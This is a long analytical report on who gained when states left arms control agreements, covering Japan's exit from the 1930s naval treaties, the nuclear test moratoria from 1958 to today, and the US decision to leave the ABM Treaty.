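Japan first asked the other powers to give notice jointly, which would have spared it the blame for ending the treaty. None agreed, and the Japanese government was "constrained to act singly", as Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. It gave notice on 29 December, two days before the deadline. One party's notice ended the treaty for all, so Japan also freed the United States from the treaty's limits.

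Japan left the treaties when its relative strength was near its peak, which looks opportunistic, but nothing suggests that it joined in order to leave. The people who signed in 1922 and 1930 thought the treaties were in Japan's interest, and their opponents within the navy later took over and pulled Japan out. The navy's demands had also grown, from 70 per cent in 1921 to a "common upper limit" by 1934, meaning the right to equal fleets.

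Japan's demand for naval equality came partly from the navy's need to win an argument at home. According to *Return to great power competition*, the navy lost control of the public debate after the London treaty and the Japanese army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931, and it campaigned from mid-1933 to regain that control. In December 1934 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, wrote that Japan had "burned her bridges behind her" by stirring up public demands for equality.

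Japan also misjudged the American response. In papers of October 1934, which share a file with the Board of Information's *Official Announcements Concerning Foreign Relations* (1943), the Navy Ministry assured officials that the end of the treaties need not lead to a building race, given conditions in the other countries, and that the navy could handle one by measures of its own. These papers were guidance for publicity, so they may overstate the navy's confidence. But Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, likewise wrote that the navy's policy rested on the premise that the United States would never build up to treaty strength.

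In September 1934 the foreign minister gave the same assurance to an American diplomat, saying that Japan had no intention of building a navy equal to the British or American one, as Neville reported in *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*. Japan thus demanded the right to parity while saying it did not mean to use it, which would have made sense only if Britain and the United States also held back.

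Grew thought Japan could not afford a naval race, since the army and navy already took about 47 per cent of the national budget and the national debt nearly equalled a year's national income. He expected Japan to seek a compromise once the Americans had shown that they would build more warships. He was right about the cost, but Japan did not compromise. Its navy knew how expensive the race would be but could no longer accept the treaty ratio that would have prevented it.

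### What the two years' notice gave each side

The American government did not punish Japan for giving notice. Its chief negotiator, Norman Davis, modified his advice of the day before and recommended against "tying a can on Japan" for doing something it had a legal right to do (Davis, *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). The secretary of state, Cordell Hull, stressed that the limits remained in force for two more years and offered to negotiate (Hull, 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*).

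The powers met in London in December 1935, and on 15 January 1936 the Japanese delegation walked out because the other powers would not accept the common upper limit. A Japanese spokesman said that Japan did not want to start a naval race, but that American building up to the treaty limits was causing "uneasiness", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Policy* (1936).

The notice period was more useful for preparation, and both sides used it. The Japanese naval staff asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns in October 1934, more than two months before Japan gave notice. The Washington treaty banned ships over 35,000 tons and guns over 16 inches, but it did not ban designing them. The designers worked through about two dozen versions before they settled on the *Yamato* class, of about 64,000 tons. Japan laid down the *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, ten months after the treaty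 expired.

American designers had also been working on new battleships, and the United States laid down the *North Carolina* on 27 October 1937, eight days before Japan laid down the *Yamato*. Britain had laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. The *North Carolina* entered service in April 1941 and the *Yamato* in December. The treaty's notice clause thus worked as the illustrative model predicts, and Japan gained no head start in battleships by leaving.

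Japan gained some secrecy by leaving the treaties. The Washington treaty had required Japan to report the dimensions of each replacement capital ship, and that duty ended with the treaty. In February 1937 the naval journalist Hector Bywater described a new Japanese programme costing a billion yen, about £66 million, as the largest since 1920–21 (Bywater, in *Japanese Navy*). Its general scope was known, but the government kept the details strictly secret. At about the same time, Grew doubted that the Japanese navy would disclose anything about its building plans.

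### The escalator clause

The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in London in March 1936. It dropped the ratios and limited only the size of ships and guns. The danger was that Japan could now build bigger ships while the signatories stayed bound.

The parties to the 1936 London treaty dealt with Japan's absence in two ways, both in the text given in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. Article 4 limited battleship guns to 14 inches but raised the limit to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty failed to accept the lower one by 1 April 1937. Article 25 contained an *escalator clause*. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, any party could notify the others of how far it intended to depart from them. The parties would then consult, and after three months each would be free to act. The 1930 treaty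 had a similar clause, which protected its members against building by countries that had not accepted its limits.

Japan triggered both provisions. By early 1937 it was the only major naval power that still opposed the 14-inch limit, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. After Japan refused the limit, the United States gave the *North Carolina* 16-inch guns. Britain had assumed that the limit would hold and had already ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships, because waiting for Japan's answer would have delayed them. Those ships therefore had smaller guns than the *North Carolina*.

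In February 1938 the American, British and French governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building battleships over 35,000 tons. Japan refused to answer. On 31 March the three governments invoked the escalator clause, and on 30 June, almost eight months after Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, they agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons.

The three governments did not learn how large the Japanese ships were until much later, and their new limit was still about 19,000 tons too low to match them. They responded without proof because they treated Japan's silence as sufficient grounds. The clause therefore shortened the detection delay, at the risk of a mistaken response if Japan had been keeping quiet about ships that complied.

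### Did leaving pay?

Across all the ship classes that the treaties limited, Japan was allowed about 763,000 tons and the United States about 1,186,000, so Japan's limit was 64 per cent of the American one. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, an account of the Japanese navy's planning in 1941, gives the navy's own view of what it had and what it expected. The table lists these figures beside the earlier ones.

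| Date | Ships compared | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Capital ships kept under the treaty | 60% |
| 1935 | Heavy cruisers, as the 1930 treaty scheduled them | 72.2%, against a final limit of about 60% |
| Late 1941 | All warships | About 70%, or 75% counting only ships fit for action |
| 1943, forecast | All warships | About 50% at best |
| 1944, forecast | All warships | 30% or less |

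By these figures, Japan was 6 to 11 percentage points better off in late 1941 than the treaty ratios would have left it. It expected to be 14 points worse off in 1943 and at least 34 points worse off in 1944. The comparison is rough because the treaties' tonnage rules and the Japanese navy's count of usable ships are different measures, but the direction of the change is hard to doubt.

The reason was American shipbuilding capacity. In May 1938 Congress authorized a fleet a fifth larger than the old treaty limits. The Two-Ocean Navy Act of July 1940 authorized about 1.3 million more tons of combat ships, which exceeded the entire fleet the treaties had allowed the United States. By the end of 1941, the Japanese navy estimated that the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of warships under construction or planned, compared with less than 320,000 tons in Japan. It thought American yards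 could build well over three times as much as Japanese yards, and perhaps five or six times as much if they converted merchant ships and used mass production.

Japan's navy estimated that the country could build ships at less than a third of the American speed. In the illustrative model, a breakout is worthwhile only at about 62 per cent or more. Because that model assumes equal building speeds, it overstates what a state with much less industry can gain by leaving. Such a state gains most from a treaty while the leader is holding back, and has the most to lose if it removes the leader's reason to do so.

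The difference in output was clearest in new battleships. The United States completed ten between 1941 and 1944, while Japan completed only the *Yamato* and its sister ship, though both were larger than any of the American ones.

The American naval buildup was only partly a result of Japan's exit. Congress passed the 1940 act soon after Germany defeated France, and the United States would have wanted a larger navy then even if Japan had stayed. The Washington treaty might not have prevented it. Article 22 let a party at war suspend its obligations, and if the remaining parties could not then agree on changes, each of them could do the same. Once Britain was at war in September 1939, the United States would have had a lawful way out. By staying, Japan might therefore have postponed the race by only about three years. That delay would still have helped Japan, because the 1938 law could not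 have exceeded the treaty limits while the treaty was in force.

### Did the treaties restrain Japan or weaken the United States?

Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the history of the American navy in the Second World War, thought that the United States would have been better prepared without any of the naval treaties. He thought they left Guam and the Philippines defenceless, and Americans suffered heavy losses winning them back. Many Japanese who lived through the defeat remembered that Japan had prospered and grown stronger relative to its rivals while the treaties lasted, and they blamed its admirals and generals for throwing this away.

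A weakness in Morison's charge is that a limit restrains only a country that would otherwise exceed it, and the United States spent most of the treaty years well below its own. Congress was still unwilling to fortify the islands once it was free to, and in 1939 the House of Representatives voted down money to improve the harbour at Guam. Japan built close to its limits, so the treaties restrained it more.

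The better version of Morison's argument is that the treaties made Americans complacent. Coolidge's hope for another conference may have kept the navy from getting six cruisers in the 1920s, though no treaty clause required that. On this view, Japan gained from American expectations about arms control as well as from the limits themselves. It lost that advantage when it gave notice of withdrawal, because this strengthened the case in Washington for building warships.

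More recent historians, whose work Dingman surveys, look at how the treaties shaped each navy's thinking. American officers lacked fortified bases, so they had to find other ways to cross the Pacific and developed carriers and submarines with a longer range. Japanese officers concentrated on ratios and on one decisive battle. They spent heavily on the *Yamato* class and neglected intelligence and the defence of merchant shipping. If this is right, Japan, the lagging side, did worse partly because it measured its security by the ratio it was bargaining over.

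The historian Stephen Pelz, in a 1974 book, dates the start of the naval race that ended at Pearl Harbor to the failed London conference of 1936. The link between the race and the war is clearest in Japan's deliberations of November 1941. On 1 November the navy minister, Shimada Shigetarō, told a conference of government and military leaders that the navy had a very good chance of victory in the early operations but could not be confident if the war went into a third year. Four days later the army's chief of staff, Sugiyama Hajime, argued that each day of delay put Japan at a greater disadvantage because it could not keep pace with the United States in an arms race.

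Leaving the treaties gave Japan the motive for preventive war that Fearon describes. Japan had been catching up with the United States, but leaving meant that it would soon fall far behind, so its relative strength would be at its highest for only a short time. The American oil embargo of 1941 made that time shorter still. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, its navy believed it had at least 70 per cent of American strength, the ratio that Katō Kanji had wanted in 1921.

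## Who gained when nuclear test moratoria ended, and why has the present one lasted?

The Soviet Union gained from ending the test moratorium of 1958–1961, but less than American officials feared. In about two months it learned a great deal about light, powerful warheads, while the United States took almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere. But the United States was ahead before the Soviet tests, was probably still ahead after them, and tested more in 1962 than in any other year. The present moratorium dates from the early 1990s. No state that signed the 1996 test ban treaty has openly tested since. The older nuclear powers have much less left to learn from testing, and each expects the others to resume testing if it does.

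### Who was ahead in 1958?

In January 1958 President Eisenhower approved a study of what each side would lose if testing stopped. A National Security Council working group, chaired by the physicist Hans Bethe, reported in March. Its members came from the Pentagon, the CIA, the president's science advisers and the Atomic Energy Commission, which designed the weapons.

The group expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes of warhead by the end of 1958. A missile can lift only so much weight, so designers competed to get a larger explosion from a lighter warhead. American heavy warheads were already close to the practical limit, but the light ones could still be improved a great deal. The Soviet Union, though behind, would probably have warheads that met most of its major military needs.

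The group thought the American lead would shrink if both countries kept testing, because both would approach the same physical limits and the Soviet Union, with further to go, would improve faster. In the illustrative model, an open race keeps the gap constant. Here it would have narrowed the gap, which gave the United States an extra reason to want a halt.

A halt could still help the less advanced side in two ways. The group assumed that Soviet capabilities would slowly approach American ones even without tests, partly through leaks and espionage. The American laboratories might also decline. Their staff could keep working and store up designs to test later if they believed the halt was temporary, but the weapons groups "would certainly deteriorate rapidly" if they believed it was permanent.

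A CIA appendix assessed how a moratorium from September 1958 would affect Soviet weapons. The declassified text of *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) omits all 16 pages of it, but the working group drew on it for its own estimates of the Soviet position, which were extrapolations from past progress. The group would not assume the Soviet Union had a powerful 1,000-pound warhead unless it successfully tested one in 1958. A few months' difference in the starting date could therefore decide whether the less advanced side had an important weapon.

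The group could not agree whether a halt would leave the United States better off militarily. The Defense Department accepted the forecasts but rejected the assumption that testing mattered more to the Soviet Union. Bethe was more confident. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), he told the acting secretary of state in November 1958 that the United States would be better placed than the Soviet Union to keep developing weapons during a long halt, because it better understood the inner workings of a nuclear weapon.

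Bethe's group also cited a December 1957 intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would probably denounce the moratorium openly and blame the West if it badly needed tests and ran a fairly high risk of detection. In 1961 the Soviet Union did openly denounce the moratorium and blame the West.

### A moratorium without inspection

Each side tried to stop at a time that suited it. The Soviet Union announced a halt at the end of March 1958, when it had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to start theirs, called Hardtack. Bethe's group advised against stopping until Hardtack was over. On 22 August Eisenhower offered to halt for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and the three agreed to open talks on 31 October about a permanent ban. All three tested hurriedly in September and October. The Soviet Union fired two more devices in early November, after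 the talks had begun. Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it anyway.

Scientists from both sides had met that summer to plan how to police a ban. They proposed about 170 monitoring posts, which would detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one *kiloton* (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. None of these posts existed when the moratorium began, and Bethe's group had estimated that even a smaller network of 70 would take about two years to build. The United States relied on its own instruments outside Soviet territory. According to Lay's papers, these could reliably identify explosions of ten kilotons or more in the air. They could detect underground explosions of that size but could not tell them from earthquakes.

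The talks stalled over inspection. In 1960 the Americans and British asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. Part of the dispute came from a mistake by the US Air Force, which had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes and so the number of suspicious events that inspectors would need to check. The work was so secret that it took several years to find the error. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". This fits well with Coe and Vaynman's argument that a weak state may refuse inspections even when it has no plan to cheat.

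On 29 December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would end two days later, leaving the United States "free" to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. From then on the American halt was voluntary, and the Soviet Union had pledged only not to test before the West did. France, which had joined neither the halt nor the talks, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by April 1961. France was an American ally, and when the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, it said that the West was still gaining from French tests.

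By the summer of 1961 the United States, the technological leader, was also preparing to leave the moratorium. Kennedy had asked a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky whether the country needed to test. The panel saw no urgent need and thought the United States would keep some technical superiority without tests "for some time". The Joint Chiefs of Staff attacked the report. Kennedy ordered preparations for tests that would begin no earlier than 1962. In early August he told the National Security Council that the country should resume testing fairly soon, but that opinion at the United Nations was a serious problem. As Burr and Montford observe, the Soviet Union removed that problem by testing first.

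### What was the Soviet head start worth?

American instruments detected the first Soviet explosion almost immediately, but restarting American tests took much longer. Kennedy asked for a first underground test larger than the first Soviet one, which was about 100 kilotons. The Atomic Energy Commission could not arrange a large test before 15 September, and the device it fired that day yielded only 2.6 kilotons.

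| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First test after the moratorium | 1 September 1961 | 15 September 1961, underground |
| First test in the atmosphere | 1 September 1961 | 25 April 1962 |
| All tests in 1961 | 59 | 10 |
| All tests in 1962 | 79 | 96 |
| Tests of about one megaton or more, all years to March 1962 | 30 | 20 |

The Soviet Union finished its whole 1961 test series before the United States resumed atmospheric testing. The yearly totals come from later counts, which differ slightly.

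When Kennedy announced the return to atmospheric testing on 2 March 1962, he said the Soviet tests had not "in and by themselves" given the Soviet Union superiority (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). But they had given Soviet laboratories data to analyse for two or three years in preparation for another series, and he saw the danger in that next series if the West stood still in the meantime. American scientists, he said, had already analysed and re-analysed the results of their own last atmospheric tests, from 1958, and could learn nothing more from them.

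Kennedy's most specific evidence was a count of tests of one to five megatons and upward (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT). The Soviet Union had carried out 14 such tests in the autumn, bringing its total to 30, while the United States had carried out 20 before the moratorium. The Soviet Union had therefore gone from four tests behind to ten ahead in about two months. The number of tests is only a rough guide to skill, but Kennedy said the Soviet tests had brought major gains in light, high-yield warheads, the class in which Bethe's group had thought there was most left to learn.

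Kennedy gave the yield of the largest Soviet bomb as 58 megatons, which was too high. Burr and Montford and Smithsonian Magazine both put it at 50. The error hardly affects his argument, because he was more worried about the smaller warheads that Soviet missiles could carry. He said the missiles did not appear able to carry a weapon as heavy as the largest bomb, which *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes as about the size of a small school bus.

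Other American assessments differed on how much of the lead remained. Time's *The Atom The Grimmest Meeting* reported an intelligence review that found Soviet weapons skill "almost equal" to American. In December 1961 American and British experts agreed that the United States was still ahead overall but might lose its lead in two or three years without atmospheric tests. In April 1962 a group of American analysts thought a Soviet technical breakthrough unlikely. Even a Soviet defence against missiles, which worried Kennedy most, could protect only key centres such as Moscow, and the United States could counter it with decoys. That July the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised Kennedy that a complete test ban would probably favour the United States because it was still ahead in smaller, high-yield weapons.

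McNamara's advice is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Soviet Union had caught up. The Soviet Union probably closed much of the gap in some kinds of warhead but did not overtake the United States. This is close to what the illustrative model predicts for a declared exit without notice, where the laggard gains only the time the leader needs to restart.

### Berlin or the laboratories?

Khrushchev may instead have broken the moratorium for political reasons, with the technical gains incidental. In June 1961 he had demanded a settlement that would end Western rights in West Berlin, and in August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. On 9 September he said he had resumed testing only because the West was threatening war over his proposals for Germany, according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*.

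American intelligence thought both technical and political motives mattered. In the State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), analysts judged that the technical reasons for testing had grown over time, and that work on missile defence was probably the most urgent. They wrote that the Western stand on Berlin had "almost certainly played a major role" in the timing. Khrushchev had already tried to press the West by displaying new aircraft, suspending troop cuts and raising the defence budget, without success. The analysts also thought he had picked the exact day to come before a conference of neutral states in Belgrade, which he expected to condemn any return to testing.

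The Berlin crisis explains the timing of the Soviet tests better than their number. The same analysts thought it very unlikely that new designs tested in September could become usable weapons within a few months, so the tests could help Khrushchev in the crisis only through the impression they made. The 50-megaton bomb, which he announced in advance, made a very strong impression. But he did not need 59 tests for that, and by Kennedy's account more than half of them were meant to develop new weapons.

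The timing of the preparations also suggests a longer plan. American analysts believed that work at the test sites had been under way for many months as a contingency, and that the Soviet leaders decided to go ahead in late July. They probably decided somewhat earlier, since Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists on 10 July that testing would resume. Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note arguing that new tests would favour the United States, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others.

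The physical preparations are harder to interpret. In 1960, during the moratorium, the Soviet Union began digging test tunnels on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. But these tunnels were for underground tests, and the work stopped for a while once atmospheric testing resumed. They show that Soviet planners wanted to be able to test again, but not that anyone had set a date. The largest bomb also relied heavily on earlier work. According to *The possibility of bigger bangs* (2021), its casing came from a design abandoned in the 1950s and its efficiency from a Soviet advance of 1958.

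The Soviet Union probably kept the option to test open throughout the moratorium and used it when the Berlin crisis made the political damage look acceptable. It is much less clear that it joined the moratorium for this purpose. Sakharov's objection suggests that the benefit of leaving was not obvious even to the people who built the weapons, since the United States, which was ahead, would then be free to test as well.

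### Can a state stay ready to resume?

Some of Kennedy's advisers had apparently suggested another moratorium during which the United States would stay ready to test. In the same address, Kennedy said his administration had studied this idea thoroughly and found it impossible to carry out. He argued that "in a society of free choice" the government could not keep its best scientists working on an experiment that might never take place, or keep large laboratories on alert in case another country broke an agreement. He also warned that if the United States did not respond, the Soviet Union might seek another uninspected halt and use it to prepare another series of tests. A lagging country that could repeat this cycle would get several months of testing alone each time.

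Kennedy was defending an unpopular decision and had reason to stress the difficulty. American scientists came out of the moratorium with ideas still to test. In October 1961 the Air Force had a list of warheads it wanted to test, including ones it later put on its Minuteman missiles, but it lacked a place to test them in the atmosphere and a decision to do so. According to the State Department, Secretary of State Dean Rusk was still writing to the Atomic Energy Commission on 29 October about his concerns over reopening the Pacific site at Eniwetok.

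Bethe's group had identified the problem more precisely in 1958, when it tied the health of the laboratories to whether their staff expected to test again. A dictatorship has an advantage here because it can order scientists to stay. The Soviet Union had a second advantage, largely unrelated to its political system, because it chose the date. It needed to have its people, devices and aircraft ready only for September 1961, whereas the United States would have had to be ready all the time.

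Kennedy first tried to deal with this in early 1962, when he told reporters that the United States would insist on inspecting for test preparations as well as explosions, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*. Such inspections would have closed the gap in the Soviet pledge of 1959, but the Soviet government was already refusing to allow less access than this. In January 1963 Kennedy postponed tests in Nevada while the talks continued, but said that the country was maintaining its readiness to test "at any time" and would not accept an indefinite moratorium again (Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*).

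### Did the 1963 safeguards work?

The talks on a complete ban failed over the number of inspections. In early 1963 the Americans and British asked for eight to ten a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three. Kennedy would have settled for five. The three governments instead signed a narrower agreement, the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so it needed no inspectors. Both rivals had finished large atmospheric series at the end of 1962, and once again they agreed to stop just after collecting their data.

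The Joint Chiefs could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it in the Senate. They had argued in April that the United States could achieve or maintain superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons technology only by testing energetically in every environment. They agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, known as the safeguards. The government had to run an aggressive programme of underground tests, maintain modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, stay able to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

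The first two safeguards worked. The United States carried out roughly 700 more underground tests by 1992, so its weapons scientists always had real experiments to prepare. Kennedy had said it was impossible to keep them waiting for tests that might never happen. But the testing also let the arms race continue. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped both superpowers develop new weapons.

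The promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests is harder to judge. For years the United States kept aircraft, instruments and a base on Johnston Island in the Pacific for this purpose, though it spent less on them from the 1970s. It never had to use them, because no party to the treaty has tested in the atmosphere since, so no one measured how long a restart would take after a real breakout. The readiness may have deterred the Soviet Union, or the Soviet Union may have been content to test underground.

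In a later moratorium, the laggard halted alone. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to join. President Reagan refused, and the United States kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, after 18 months in which only the United States had learned from new tests.

### Entering the present moratorium

The present halt began as a series of separate decisions. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. President Mitterrand suspended French tests in April 1992, while China went on testing. President Clinton extended the American halt in July 1993 and threatened to prepare new tests if another country tested first. China tested that October. Clinton ordered preparations but did not test, and negotiations for a complete ban went ahead.

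France and China, which had the two smaller programmes, hurried to finish testing as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty came closer. In June 1995 the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced a last series, and France carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996. The French government said it needed them to check a new warhead and to gather data that would let it simulate explosions later. China tested four times between May 1995 and July 1996 and announced a moratorium on the day of the last test. The treaty opened for signature that September, and both countries signed.

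France is the clearest case of a state that gained by leaving a moratorium. It had little to fear from a response, because the United States and Russia wanted the test ban treaty more than new data, and France had promised to stop testing in time to sign it. It faced protests and boycotts around the world, and ended the series early after planning up to eight tests. China could not be accused of breaking a promise, because it joined the halt only after it had finished testing. Together, the cases suggest that a technologically weaker state can do better by joining late than by joining early and then leaving.

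### What the treaty does and does not bind

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, has no expiry date and allows withdrawal on six months' notice. It can enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). China and the United States are among the nine. The treaty's monitoring network already operates and can detect an explosion above one kiloton with high probability. But inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force, so a state might get away with a very small explosion.

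The United States replaced testing with *stockpile stewardship*. It inspects ageing weapons, simulates explosions on supercomputers and takes X-ray images of imploding components. It also conducts *subcritical* tests, in which conventional explosives compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. This programme gives weapons scientists difficult work to do, as underground tests did after 1963. The safeguards Clinton attached to the treaty in 1995 again included commitments to maintain strong laboratories and the ability to resume testing.

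However, the United States has become less able to resume testing quickly. In plans published in the late 2010s, the U.S. agency responsible for warheads allowed six to ten months for a simple underground test and two to three years for one with full instruments. In 1961, the country carried out an underground test ten days after Kennedy ordered testing to resume. If a rival resumed testing by surprise, as the Soviet Union did that year, the United States would therefore be less ready to follow than it was then.

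Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023. President Putin presented this as matching the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. Russia remains a signatory and said that it would not test unless the United States did. In this report's terms, Russia is still in the moratorium, though it has made leaving easier.

The American position became less clear in October 2025. Days after Russia announced successful tests of a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo, President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Defense Department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' programmes. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that Russia had tested delivery systems without a nuclear explosion, and that the Energy Department, not the Defense Department, is responsible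 for testing warheads. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify what Trump meant. The energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. On 5 November Putin still asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian nuclear tests.

In early 2026 the United States accused China of secretly carrying out a very small explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the test ban treaty, says that data from the monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive. Its director, Daryl Kimball, said in October 2026 that 188 states had signed the treaty and that none was openly violating the ban. He also warned that a renewed American test would probably set off a chain of tests by others. The immediate danger to the moratorium may thus be a suspected secret test that nobody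 can prove or disprove, since a government can use the suspicion to justify leaving the moratorium itself.

### Why has leaving not paid?

The most important difference from 1961 is that the main nuclear powers have much less to learn from testing. Bethe's group expected that continued testing would bring both rivals close to the limits of what warheads can do, and the two countries then tested underground for almost three more decades. The world has seen more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, over half of them American. The states that have tested since 1996 fit this explanation: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty, and all were at an early stage, when a state can learn a great deal from a few tests.

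China may be the exception among the signatories. It has carried out only about 45 tests, so it could probably learn more from a new series than the United States or Russia could. But a Chinese test would free the Americans to resume, and they have better instruments and far more past data to compare with the results. The United States could also learn something by testing, but it would give China a reason to catch up. The leader therefore benefits from a halt, much as Bethe, though not his whole group, expected in 1958.

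A short head start is also worth less than it would be in a race with a decisive finish, because each of the main powers can already destroy its rivals' cities and a slightly better warhead would not change that. This may explain why no rival has tried to exploit the long American restart delay. In the illustrative model, a delay of that length would invite a breakout, but only because the winner there gains a lasting prize. Secret tests also offer little, since those small enough to escape detection yield less information than larger ones.

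These conditions could change. Satellite images published in 2023 showed new construction at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites. The treaty does not forbid such work. If one of the three concluded that it needed a new type of warhead that it could not trust without a full test, it would have a reason to resume testing. A less prepared rival might again need months or years to respond with its own tests.

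## Why did the stronger side leave the ABM Treaty?

The United States signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, when Congress would pay for only a small missile defence, and left it in 2002 to build a different one. Some officials who shaped the treaty had hoped the country would do this. But most of the treaty's other supporters wanted a lasting limit, and the country stayed for 30 years. Leaving allowed it to build a defence against small attacks, but not one that could stop a Russian attack.

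### What did the treaty ban?

An ABM system tracks incoming nuclear warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles to destroy them. This defence threatened *deterrence*, which rested on each superpower's ability to strike back after an attack. A country that struck first could destroy many of its rival's missiles on the ground, so its own interceptors would face only what *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) calls a "ragged" retaliation. Even a defence too weak to stop a full attack might stop a retaliation that weak, so in a crisis both sides would be more tempted to strike first.

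Defences could also speed up the building of missiles. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences reduced the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons (Burr, 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*). If both countries had defended their whole territory, each would have wanted more missiles, carrying more warheads apiece, to get through the other's defences. The extra warheads would then have given both countries a reason to build more interceptors.

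The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) therefore kept both countries open to attack. These were its main rules:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Defending the whole country | Banned |
| Fixed sites on land | Two per country, each with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors |
| Systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles | No development, testing or deployment |
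| Testing fixed land-based systems | Allowed at agreed ranges, with up to 15 launchers |
| New early-warning radars | Only on the edge of the country, facing outward |
| Research that stopped short of testing | Not banned |

The treaty allowed each side two missile-defense sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect a field of long-range missiles. A 1974 protocol cut this to one each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow. The United States kept its site beside a missile field in North Dakota, but Congress closed it soon afterward.

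The radar rule covered the slowest part of a defence to build. Large radars took years, while factories could produce interceptors much faster. A chain of large radars in the interior would so be an early sign that a country was preparing to defend all its territory.

### Who was ahead in 1972?

The Soviet Union had more missile defence equipment in place, but the United States had better technology. Soviet Galosh interceptors already stood outside Moscow while the United States was still building its first Safeguard site, according to the U.S. Army's *SALT Agreements Signed*. The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* describes how, by the mid-1960s, the Americans were developing more advanced data processing and phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically instead of turning an antenna. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that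 American electronics, computing and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better system than any the Soviet Union could build.

Neither country could yet stop a determined attack. The CIA reported in August 1970 that the Soviet Union had significantly scaled back its plans for Moscow's missile defense, probably because it saw that an attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors. The United States led in knowledge but not in deployed hardware.

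The American programme also lacked political support. In March 1969 Laird proposed 12 Safeguard sites. That August the Senate approved the first phase only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie.

### Why did the leader sign?

On the competitive reading of arms control, a state signs an agreement to slow its rival where the rival is strong. Maurer (2018) applies this reading to the ABM Treaty in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*. The Soviet Union was making rapid progress, and Congress would not fund a comparable American system. The treaty held the Soviet Union to roughly the level that Congress would fund, while the United States kept testing at Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, until its technology matured. Maurer extended the argument in *Competitive arms control* (2022), which presents steering nuclear competition towards American strengths as a central purpose of the talks.

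Laird and Packard's changes of position fit this reading well. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, they wanted all 12 sites in early 1969 but switched to supporting a strict limit that autumn, once they saw that Congress would not fund them. In 1970 the Senate seemed willing to pay for more sites beside missile fields. By 1971 the Defense Department was demanding four American sites for every Soviet one. It then proposed placing thousands of interceptors across all American missile silos, while the Soviet Union kept its single site. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they thought the Soviet Union would accept only equality.

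Laird's side won the terms that made a later exit useful. The State Department and the arms control agency would have accepted a complete ban, which would have been easier to verify because any test would have violated it. Laird and Packard accepted a higher risk of Soviet cheating so that American tests could continue. Officials who shared their view also insisted on a withdrawal clause, which the Soviet negotiators thought unnecessary. Laird told the Senate in June 1972 that the United States would "vigorously pursue a comprehensive ABM technology program" under the treaty.

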